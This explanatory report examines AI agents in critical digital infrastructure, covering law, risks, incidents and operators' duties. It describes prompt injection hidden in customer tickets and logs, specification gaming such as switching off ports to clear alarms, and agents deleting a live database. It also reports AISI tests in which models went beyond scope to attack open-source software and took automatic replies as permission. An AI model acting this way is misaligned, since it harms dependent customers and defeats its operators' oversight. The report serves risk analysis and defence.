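# AI Agents in Critical Digital Infrastructure: Ethical Requirements and Conformity with Security Standards

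## What is critical digital infrastructure, and what do AI agents do there?

Critical digital infrastructure consists of the networks and computing services that other essential services run on. It includes internet exchanges, where separate networks exchange traffic; the domain-name system (DNS), which turns a web address into the numerical address that computers use; and cloud platforms, data centres and public telecom networks. Hospitals, banks, water companies and emergency call centres depend on it, usually through companies they do not control.

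An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies that run digital infrastructure have automated routine work for decades. Agents extend this automation to work that used to need an engineer's judgement, such as finding out why a link has failed and choosing a repair. Most security rules for these companies assume that each account is used by a person or a predictable program, and an agent is neither.

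### What counts as critical

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems, uses the phrase "critical digital infrastructure" in point 2 of its Annex III. That point, in the online copy at SpringLex (2024), covers AI systems that serve as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure", alongside road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's article of definitions has an entry for critical infrastructure in general and none for the digital kind. The link to a concrete list stands in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of a European law and have no binding force by themselves. The pointer in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* leads to point 8 of the annex to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law under which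 member states identify the organisations whose services society cannot do without. That point of the European Union directive has nine entries:

- internet exchange points
- DNS service providers, except the operators of the root name servers at the top of the system
- registries for top-level domains such as .com or .fr
- cloud computing services
- data centre services
- content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages and video close to the people who request them
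- trust service providers, which supply electronic signatures and the certificates that prove a website's identity
- public electronic communications networks
- electronic communications services open to the public

Each entry describes a kind of company. A router is critical because of who runs it and for whom, so the same type of router in an office is not critical. Firms that supply AI models have no entry of their own, even though a network company may come to depend on one of these firms for repairs.

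McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, Annex III point 2 covers an AI system only if the company using it has the formal status of "critical entity" under the directive. The same system at a competitor without that status is not covered. The company does not have to tell its AI supplier that it has the status and can simply require compliance in the purchase contract, so the supplier may never learn that its product runs critical infrastructure. The Commission put the draft out for comment until 23 June 2026, and the final guidelines could still change these points.

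US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* traces the definition to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Federal policy divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, each under a designated federal agency, and the most recent presidential memorandum on the subject kept that arrangement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025). Telecom networks belong to the communications sector, while cloud and domain-name services mostly belong to information technology, so no single sector closely matches the EU's point 8. A shorter list of "systemically important entities" cuts across the sectors. According to the *National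 Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, this list helps officials decide where to send federal help first.

American policy has been under review since an executive order of March 2025, which Brown, in *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, described as shifting responsibility towards states, localities and individuals. The 16 sectors were still in place in September 2026, when Brown, Brown and White (2026), in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, warned companies that they would have to work out for themselves whether they belonged to one, since new federal incident-reporting rules would probably apply on that basis. A regional telecom company fairly clearly counts as critical under the American scheme, while in the EU its status depends on a decision by its national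 government. In both places the company is likely to be private, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that private owners hold much of the infrastructure while the public shares the risk of its failure.

### The parts of an agent

European law does not define "agent". The AI Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The paper distinguishes agents by a combination of functions: they break a goal into sub-tasks and order them, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things outside themselves such as files or databases, and adjust their plans according to the results.

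The model at the centre is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce the next piece of text from what came before. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it carries out the actions. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to show a router's error counters, the software runs the command and feeds the reply back to the model as new text. The model then produces another request, and the loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or a limit on time or steps is reached.

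Tools are the commands that the surrounding software will run on request. Memory is whatever the software stores between steps or between jobs and later gives back to the model. Permissions belong to the account under which the tools run. This matters for security because a router that receives a command checks the account's rights and has no access to the text that led to it. Triggers are the conditions that start the agent without anyone asking. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds the goal that the designers set, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and the metrics by which they judge the agent's work. Some agents can also start other agents to handle part of a job.

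Sellers use the word "agent" far more loosely. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares leading firms' definitions and finds that autonomy is the only feature they share, and that the firms disagree about autonomy too. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey has described customer-service chatbots as rudimentary agents. The brief warns that a vendor can sell even a script, a fixed sequence of instructions, as an agent.

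A script, a chatbot and an agent would each respond differently if a fibre link between two towns started to lose data. A script follows steps that its author fixed in advance, such as switching the port off and on again when the error rate passes a threshold. It does the same at every alarm, even when a restart cannot cure the fault, and an engineer can read every action it might take before it runs. With a chatbot, the engineer pastes in the alarm, reads some suggestions and types the commands herself, so a bad suggestion does no damage until a person acts on it. An agent receives the alarm and has access to the routers, but nobody has written down the steps it will follow. It may restart the port, detect that the errors persist, look up another route and move the traffic there. This flexibility is the reason to buy an agent, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand what the agent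 will do, only what its account allows it to do.

### What agents do in this field

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they give no figures. It is easier to establish what kinds of work these systems do than how much of it they do.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page on the AI Act, gives examples of AI in the operation of digital infrastructure, such as managing trouble tickets, answering technicians' questions from a maintenance guide, predicting network load and tuning the network to customers' needs. It also mentions a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Whether any of these legally counts as "high-risk" depends largely on whether its failure would harm people or property. Most of these systems predict or advise.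 In one of the Commission's examples from the electricity grid, the AI system warns the control centre and a human operator then switches the loads, whereas an AI agent could also do the switching.

Configuration changes often reach live systems through code. Nannini and colleagues describe a software-operations agent that takes a task description, writes and tests code, stores it in the company's repository, deploys it to a staging copy of the system and monitors the deployment pipeline. Many cloud companies keep network and server settings as text files in such a repository, so an agent that only writes code can alter infrastructure without logging in to a router.

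The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario in which an update agent installs security fixes on a company's devices, using write access across their file systems. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes agentic AI to scale up network defence and lists telecom systems and data centres among the infrastructure to harden, according to Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*. The monitoring tools in the Commission's examples only alert security staff, but an agent with wider permissions could also block traffic or disconnect a machine.

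CSIS cites a survey in which 35 percent of organisations across 116 countries had begun to use agentic AI, but this figure cannot support an estimate of how many live networks an agent can change today. The survey covers many kinds of organisations without counting telecom or cloud companies separately, and "begun to use" can mean a trial on office paperwork. CSIS itself describes problems with how agents are defined, and if firms call scripts and chatbots agents, some of the 35 percent probably counted those.

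### A fault-repair agent at a regional operator

An invented example makes the later questions concrete. A regional operator sells broadband and mobile service and rents out cloud servers from its own two data centres. Its customers include a hospital, a water company and the region's emergency call centre, and its government has designated it a critical entity. It has bought a fault-repair agent from a software firm, which built the agent on a language model hosted by an AI laboratory. Under the AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the software firm is the "provider" of the system, the laboratory is the "provider" of the model, and the network company is the "deployer". The Act uses "operator" for all of them, as well as for importers and distributors, but in telecoms the word means the company that runs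 the network, which is the more useful sense.

The agent starts when the monitoring system raises a major or critical alarm, when someone files a ticket (the record of a reported fault) in the network category, or when the duty engineer asks. Its goal is to restore service with as little downtime as possible. It has six tools.

| Tool | What the agent can do | What the tool blocks |
|---|---|---|
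| Alarm feed | Read every alarm from routers, servers and the data centres' cooling and power equipment | Silencing or deleting alarms |
| Ticket system | Read all tickets, including customers' own words and attachments; add notes; change a ticket's status | Deleting tickets |
| Network map | Look up devices, the links between them and the customers behind each link | Any change to the map |
| Router settings | Read the settings of every router; on the 300 edge routers, which serve particular towns and customers, switch ports on or off and change which route traffic prefers | Passwords, firewall rules and software versions on any router; any change to the 8 core routers, which join the whole network, until the duty engineer approves it |
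| Service restart | Restart the DNS servers, the customer login service and the cloud control software, one at a time | Shutting a service down for good; deleting data |
| Staff chat | Post messages to the duty engineer | Messages to anyone outside the company |

All six tools run under one service account, an account that belongs to a piece of software. The account's key does not expire, and the account has the same rights outside planned maintenance as during it. Static keys are one of the weaknesses that the Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns about, since a thief can keep using a stolen one. The agent cannot change the account's rights, reach the open internet or start other agents. It keeps a file of notes on past repairs, reading it at the start of each job and adding to it at the end. Every tool logs the account name, the command and the time.

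The agent has no tool for controlling industrial equipment, but some of the edge routers carry the links to the data centres' cooling controllers and the water company's pumping stations. A change to one of those routers can therefore cut off that equipment.

On an ordinary night, an alarm shows that a town's edge router is losing data on its main link. The agent checks the network map, which shows that the router also has a slower second link and serves 4,000 households and a clinic. Two new tickets mention dropped calls, and the router's error counters have climbed for an hour, a pattern that fits a failing optical module. The agent changes the route preference to move traffic to the second link, then checks the alarm feed again and finds that the alarm has cleared. It adds notes to the tickets and messages the duty engineer to ask for the module to be replaced. Every action is one listed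 in the table, and the repair is a good one, but no person decided to leave the clinic on the slower link until morning.

### Law, standard, guidance, certificate

People in the industry tend to confuse laws, standards, guidance and certificates, but the consequences of ignoring each are quite different. A law binds the operator whether it agrees or not, and an authority can punish a breach. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act or the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that amended it, applies directly in every member state. A directive obliges each state to pass its own law, so the details vary from country to country. A standard is a technical specification that a standards body agrees and publishes, and following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract demands it. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard as a "harmonised standard", a product that follows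 it is presumed to conform with the law behind it. The harmonised standards for the AI Act were still drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. Guidance is advice, such as the recommendation by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An operator that lets an agent restart its DNS servers is hardly following that advice. This alone is not an offence, but the operator will have to explain its decision if a restart goes wrong. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular product or organisation met a particular standard at the time of the check. The regional operator could hold a valid certificate for its information security management and still have no evidence about its agent, because the assessment took place the year before the agent was introduced.

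## What goes wrong when agents act on live systems?

The regional operator's agent can move a town's traffic to a slower link even when that is the wrong repair, because its account has permission to give the command and the router accepts it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the causes of such failures into five groups.

| Risk group | What the agencies include in it | The weakness in the fault-repair agent |
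|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent with more access than its task needs; stolen or forged agent identities | One account covers all 300 edge routers, though a typical repair concerns one or two |
| Design and configuration | Outside components that nobody vetted; permission checks that run only at start-up; poor separation between systems | The account has the same rights on a quiet night as during planned maintenance |
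| Behaviour | Shortcuts that meet a goal and defeat its purpose; misread requests; instructions from attackers | The agent reads customers' own words in tickets |
| Structure | Faults that spread between connected agents, tools and suppliers | Notes from one repair feed into the next |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace to a particular decision or component | The tools log each command and leave out the text that led to it |

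An accident usually requires weaknesses from several groups at once. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it introduces the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains access to everything the agent can reach, a pattern that security engineers call a confused deputy. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's own account carries out each step. The agencies wrote these scenarios to explain the risks and do not estimate how often any of the five occurs.

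### Instructions hidden in a ticket

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, alarms and customer complaints as one run of text, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may follow them wherever they occur. Developers can train a model to rank the operator's instructions above everything else and can label the rest as untrusted. These measures make an injected instruction less likely to succeed, but they do not guarantee that it will fail.

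Suppose a broadband customer reports a slow connection and adds a sentence, addressed to any automated system that reads the ticket, saying that the fix is to send the district's traffic over the backup link. That evening an alarm goes off in the same district, and the agent collects recent tickets about the routers involved, so the customer's sentence appears in the model's input a few lines below a real alarm. If the model treats the sentence as guidance, it requests a change to the route preference. The router makes the change because the agent's account is allowed to change routes on edge routers, and the log shows an ordinary command from the usual account.

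The customer needed no password and did not break into any system. The limits on the agent's tools still apply, so a hidden instruction cannot make the agent open the firewall or change a core router without the duty engineer. But it can trigger any action the agent may take alone, including changes to the edge routers that connect the cooling controllers and pumping stations.

Malicious instructions can also reach the agent through log entries, which often contain text that outsiders chose, such as the name someone typed into the customer login page. A filter that covers only tickets would miss them. The agent's notes can prolong the effect. If the agent records that the district needs the backup link, it will read this as its own finding at the start of later jobs, long after someone has closed the ticket. The agencies recommend filters and checks on every input, but say only that such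 measures "can partially mitigate" the common risks.

The instruction can also be given openly. The agencies describe an employee outside the privileged IT group who asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

### A goal met in the wrong way

Specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose, can happen without an attacker. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates because they require a reboot. Uptime improves while known security holes stay open, and the uptime figure does not show why it improved.

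The regional operator's router tool closes that loophole by blocking changes to software versions. But the agent's goal of restoring service with as little downtime as possible still needs a measure. Suppose the software firm measures the minutes between an alarm and its clearance. When a link starts to lose data, the agent could spend forty minutes tracing the cause while the alarm stays active. It could also switch off the port, which would clear the alarm within a minute because a link that carries no data produces no errors. Customers behind the link would then crowd onto another route or lose their connection. The rule against silencing alarms does not prevent this, because the agent never touches the alarm. The agent can also mark the tickets as resolved, which improves another common measure of repair work.

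This is hard to detect because the commands may be the same as in a good repair. On the ordinary night described earlier, moving the town's traffic to the second link was a sensible stopgap, and a request for a new optical module followed. Without that request, the same command would have left 4,000 households on a slow link indefinitely, and a manager who counts cleared alarms would rate the two nights the same. The agencies advise developers to include security constraints as well as performance when they score an agent in testing. For a repair agent, the score could also include the hours customers spend on backup links and the number of faults that return within a week.

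### An error passed from agent to agent

The operator's agent cannot start other agents, but suppose the operator later divides the work among three agents, one to diagnose faults, one to change the routers and one to report to the duty engineer. The diagnosing agent reads a network map that is a month out of date and reports that the second link has room for the evening's traffic. The repair agent isn't told the map's age and moves the traffic. The second link fills up and drops data, and the routers at its far end raise alarms. Each alarm starts another job, in which the diagnosing agent finds another link that seems to have room. Meanwhile, the reporting agent correctly tells the duty engineer that the original fault has cleared.

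The agencies' scenario for structural risk is similar. A small flaw in coordination makes agents plan the same work repeatedly and hand each other unclear tasks, until the extra traffic strains the system. Parts of the system begin to fail, some agents fill the gaps with invented output, and the next agents treat that output as fact.

Handovers matter because errors accumulate across steps. If a repair has ten steps, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 82 percent. Halving the error rate of every step raises this to about 90 percent, and a check after each step that catches and corrects four mistakes in five raises it to about 96 percent. Real mistakes are seldom independent, since a false statement at the start makes later mistakes more likely, so it helps to check early. The check must also use its own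 source of information. A supervising agent would find the error by reading the traffic counters on the second link, but not by reading the diagnosing agent's statement.

### Two accidents on cloud platforms

On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in an account published by Tom's Hardware, the agent ran into an obstacle and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database, and a single command deleted both the database and its backups in nine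 seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation of why one command was enough. The agent had found a long-lived access token, in effect a password for software, in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but its instructions did not make clear which kind to create. Railway's website delays deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them, but the programming interface the agent used had no such delay. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable to the customer, although Railway kept separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

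OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also disrupted the company's customers. Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). That gap is hard to reconcile with a 30-hour outage. The OECD summary, which is machine-written, also lists a significant data loss, while Railway reports a full recovery. It is safe to conclude that the outage lasted more than a day and that the data was recovered.

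Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab also criticises agents in general. He writes that nobody had told this one to delete a database, and that it did so as a step towards fixing something unrelated. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on. That fits this case, but he offers no data for the general comparison. He also writes that an agent cannot go rogue if it connects through Railway's newer interface, which has a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because every harmful action in the fault-repair examples above uses a tool from a fixed list.

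The other accident happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in mid-December 2025, and Amazon disputes the press account of it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, for 13 hours in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The agent had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval.

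Amazon replied that a misconfigured role, not AI, had caused a brief interruption. It said that any developer tool or manual action could have produced the same fault and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported a separate outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI assistant. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower statement from Amazon, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing service.

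Amazon and the newspaper both accept that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon's published reply does not mention the reported deletion. Its argument about permissions is sound, because a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whoever ordered it. But the argument does not show that an engineer with the same role would have deleted the environment, and a company needs to know whether that is true before it lets agents do an engineer's work. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no counts. It has also not published its usual kind of technical report. The newest entry in AWS's online list of post-event summaries was for October 2025 in a copy from July 2026.

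### A failure of ordinary automation

The October 2025 entry concerns a much larger failure, caused by conventional software. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault in the Northern Virginia region's domain-name records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply those plans independently, so the work continues if one fails.

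Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was out of date. The clean-up deleted that old plan too, which removed every address for the service. This left the record empty and the system in a state that no Enactor could update.

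Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, mostly because of its after-effects. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Engineers had no recovery procedure for this, so they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system by hand. Later, new servers joined before their network settings arrived, which caused automatic health checks to take working equipment out of service until engineers switched off the automatic response.

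Much of this could happen with agents too. A permission check that runs only at start-up fails as the Enactor's check did, because the situation changes after the check passes. The reconnecting servers resemble the repair agents that keep shifting traffic from one full link to another. Long before language models existed, errors spread through connected systems faster than operators could respond.

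Repair after an agent's error would be different, however. AWS could reconstruct the exact order of events, switch off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promise to remove the flaw before turning them on again. Once engineers have removed such a flaw from a conventional program, the same events no longer trigger it. Agents can act differently even when their instructions appear identical, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. A company can therefore correct one bad decision by an agent without knowing whether the next, slightly different fault will produce another. That is one reason why Railway and Amazon both changed the agent's surroundings, through delays and peer review. After October, AWS similarly decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic among servers, can remove at a time, a limit that works whatever the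 cause of the next error.

### What tests have measured

Tests can measure how often the kinds of failure seen in accidents happen under set conditions. In fault-repair benchmarks, an agent has to diagnose and fix problems in a system set up for the purpose. The best-known early one is AIOpsLab, a framework for evaluating agents that run cloud systems. Newer ones aim for more realism. *SREGym* (2026) uses a live system with detailed failure scenarios, and *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents continuously as the system under them changes. Testing agents on a changing system matters for live networks, as the Enactor's outdated check shows.

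*Incident-Arena* (2026) notes in its references that frontier models, the most capable ones available, scored below 50 percent on ITBench-AA, which IBM Research presented in 2026 as the first benchmark for agentic enterprise IT tasks. Models released since then may do better. An agent can fail a task by doing nothing, by naming the wrong cause or by breaking something that worked. For an operator, only the last of these is an accident, and a single pass rate does not separate them.

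High scores would also need careful interpretation. *Incident-Arena* has 20 human-written tasks, and its subtitle refers to "the last nine of reliability". Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9 percent is three nines. If the tasks were a random sample of real faults, an agent with a true failure rate of 14 percent would still solve all 20 about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below some value is about three divided by that value. Showing three nines would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

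Even a perfect repair record would not show how an agent behaves when the permitted route is blocked, as it was for the agent at PocketOS. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured this in a different field. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI models in simulated security exercises. Each model had a target it was allowed to attack, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model went beyond its target and tried to put harmful code into other people's open-source software. They designed the test after agents in real evaluations had attacked outside organisations, but the models in the simulation could not reach any real system.

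GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached this most serious stage in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers wrote scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour and switched off the filters with which OpenAI tries to block it, so these are not rates for everyday use. They also suspect that some of the behaviour arose because the model had noticed signs of a simulation. However, some runs ended only because time ran out, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

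For operators, the effect of clearer instructions is more useful to know than the overall violation rate. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led to violations and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Violations fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 percent) to 4 of 49 (8 percent).

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs. Each time, the test software sent the same automatic reply, which told the model to go on and use its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs the model treated this reply as permission, sometimes after describing it in its written reasoning as probably automatic. Many companies' chat systems also send automatic replies. If the regional operator's staff chat acknowledges messages automatically at night, the operator's agent could mistake an acknowledgement for approval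 of a repair it had asked about.

The problem affects models from more than one company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to a security incident at AISI itself, reports that most of the models tested sometimes took such actions in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. When models held back, some wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. Practical obstacles give an operator less assurance, because the next system may not have them. The researchers found some of the transcripts hard to interpret, so how the reasons divide is only indicative.

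### Why these results do not add up to a failure rate

The evidence above does not show how many harmful actions to expect per thousand actions on live systems, a figure that would help an operator choose between an agent, an engineer and a conventional program. The accounts of the PocketOS and Kiro accidents each describe one bad decision but not how many decisions the same agent made without harm. Benchmark results are per task, and a task may involve one action or fifty. AISI's percentages come from situations that researchers chose because they invite misconduct.

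Comparing agents fairly with people would be difficult even with complete records. If the regional operator gives its agent the routine faults and leaves the strange ones to its engineers, the agent will have the better record even if the engineers are more careful. Someone would also have to decide what counts as harm. The agent's tools log every command, so counting actions is easy, but the logs don't show whether a change left a clinic on a slow link for a week.

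The number of changes needed to establish reliability is another obstacle. By the rule of thumb above, the operator needs about 30,000 changes without a serious outage to be 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 10,000 causes one. An agent that makes 20 changes a night would take about four years to make that many, and by then its model would be long out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI has already followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Each new model may behave differently, so the count would have to start again. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

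A failure rate per action would also leave out the damage each failure does. AWS's DNS automation maintains hundreds of thousands of records for DynamoDB and updates them frequently, so its failure rate per update must have been very low, yet one failure disrupted services for most of a day. If the fault-repair agent restarts the wrong DNS server, the hospital and the emergency call centre may lose service along with everyone else, however many correct restarts came before.

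## What do operators owe the people who depend on the service?

Unlike chatbot users, people who depend on a regional network usually cannot stop using it if they distrust it. In some towns the regional operator owns the only fibre line, and a patient in a hospital that rents this line has no contract with the operator. These people had no say in giving a fault-repair agent access to 300 routers, but they lose their service if a misleading ticket leads the agent to make a mistake. The operator saves the cost of a second night-shift engineer whether or not anything goes wrong, so it is risking other people's safety partly for its own benefit.

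A clause in the customer contract does not give customers a real choice about the risk, because anyone who rejects it has to live without a phone line. The operator therefore has to be able to justify the risk to the people who bear it. They could reasonably ask whether the risk was necessary, whether mistakes can be put right, whether mistakes always harm the same people, what happens to the information the agent reads, and whom they can call. Each question leads to a duty, and outsiders can check whether an operator meets that duty only if it is stated as a specific requirement.

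### Five duties

The operator should use an agent only where it does better than a safer alternative. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping work of little value. For the regional operator, the realistic alternatives are a script for common faults, an agent that diagnoses but leaves the commands to the engineer, and a second engineer at night. The operator must compare these options in writing, on the same set of past faults, before the agent goes live and again whenever its model changes. The agent should then handle only the kinds of fault where it did better than the alternatives.

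Operators should also keep harm reversible, which is stricter than requiring that commands be reversible. An engineer can undo a route change in seconds, but someone may already have died after a failed emergency call. For every tool that can change something, staff should have rehearsed a way to undo its changes before an interruption becomes dangerous. Many routers can already apply a change provisionally and restore the old settings unless the change is confirmed within a few minutes. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, recommend strictly separating tools that only read from tools that can act, and the undo requirement applies to the latter.

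A repair agent can also do a different kind of harm by exposing what it reads. A ticket may mention that a customer uses a dialysis machine at home, and the agent sends such text to the AI laboratory that hosts its model. The operator cannot recall the text once it is sent. For each kind of data, the operator should therefore be able to state why a repair needs it, which companies receive it and when they delete it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the basic task of any company that provides an agent is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An auditor could test the inventory by sampling a hundred of the model's inputs at random and counting the personal details that the repairs did not need.

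Fairness matters because a risk that is worth taking overall can still fall on the same people every time. After each outage, the operator should record how long each area waited for service to return and for emergency calls to work again. Once a year, it should check whether rural or poorer areas waited longer than can be explained by the difficulty of the repairs.

Finally, the operator should tell people that an agent can change the network, explain serious failures to them and give them a way to complain. Telling customers about the agent lets them object and prepare, for example by keeping a phone on another network, but it does not amount to asking permission, since they cannot opt out. The complaint line should lead to a person who can stop the agent, and anyone can test the line by making a trial complaint and timing the response.

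### The Optus failure

A network change run entirely by people caused one of the worst recent telecom failures, so these duties do not clearly favour keeping engineers in charge of every change. At half past midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, carried out a firewall upgrade that its chief executive, Stephen Rue, called "regular", according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. TelSoc's *News and Events* reports that Optus had planned the work weeks ahead and rated it as low risk. The engineers followed a procedure that omitted a necessary step, moving traffic away from the firewall before isolating it. Ordinary voice calls took another route, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed.

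About 75 percent of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of Optus's network did not connect, according to ACS's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths. After an independent review in December, Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) put the number of deaths related to unconnected calls at two.

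Kerry Schott, who led the review for the Optus board, found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose and approved the wrong method, according to RNZ (2025). Some engineers also missed the meetings where they should have assessed the effects of the work. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by a writer on software failures, criticises the review for listing individual errors when the technology industry at least professes to hold reviews without blame. A list of people's errors does not explain why the wrong procedure was easy to choose, and an AI agent with the same unclear plan and library of procedures could have made the same mistake.

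The mistake became deadly because it lasted more than 13 hours. Rue said that the network's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the change, and that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls. Six hundred failed calls barely change a national network's traffic totals. According to The Edge Singapore, Schott found that Optus lacked automated safeguards that should have detected the problem within minutes. Customers had told the company's call centres about it early in the day, but senior teams remained unaware. A direct line from the call centres to the engineers would have alerted them to the problem.

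A phone that cannot reach its own network for an emergency call should "camp on" to another company's network. On 18 September this also failed for many callers, and Schott described the failure as possibly an industry-wide problem.

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, set out to investigate the rules on emergency calls, telling people about outages and welfare checks, according to papers that the Department of Infrastructure released under freedom of information law. Welfare checks are attempts to find out whether people whose emergency calls failed are safe. They fit the duty to tell affected people, and an operator can prepare for them by making sure it has a list of failed emergency calls within minutes of a fault.

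### The harm of waiting for an engineer

Optus also provides the best argument for automation. If about 450 emergency calls failed over roughly thirteen and a half hours, the average was about 33 an hour. An agent that noticed the problem at one in the morning and reversed the change would have prevented nearly all of those failures. An operator that keeps its agent switched off out of caution is also deciding for its customers, who wait longer after every fault.

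This argument can be strong, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a night-time fault cuts off 4,000 customers. The duty engineer needs 60 minutes to wake up, log in and find the cause, while the agent needs 10, so the agent saves about 3,300 customer-hours of outage. Suppose the agent also occasionally makes a mistake that the engineer would have avoided, and takes down DNS for all 200,000 customers for three hours, which adds 600,000 customer-hours. The agent still does less harm in total if it makes this mistake in fewer than one repair in 180. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, about 540 repairs without such an outage would be good evidence that its error rate is below that threshold.

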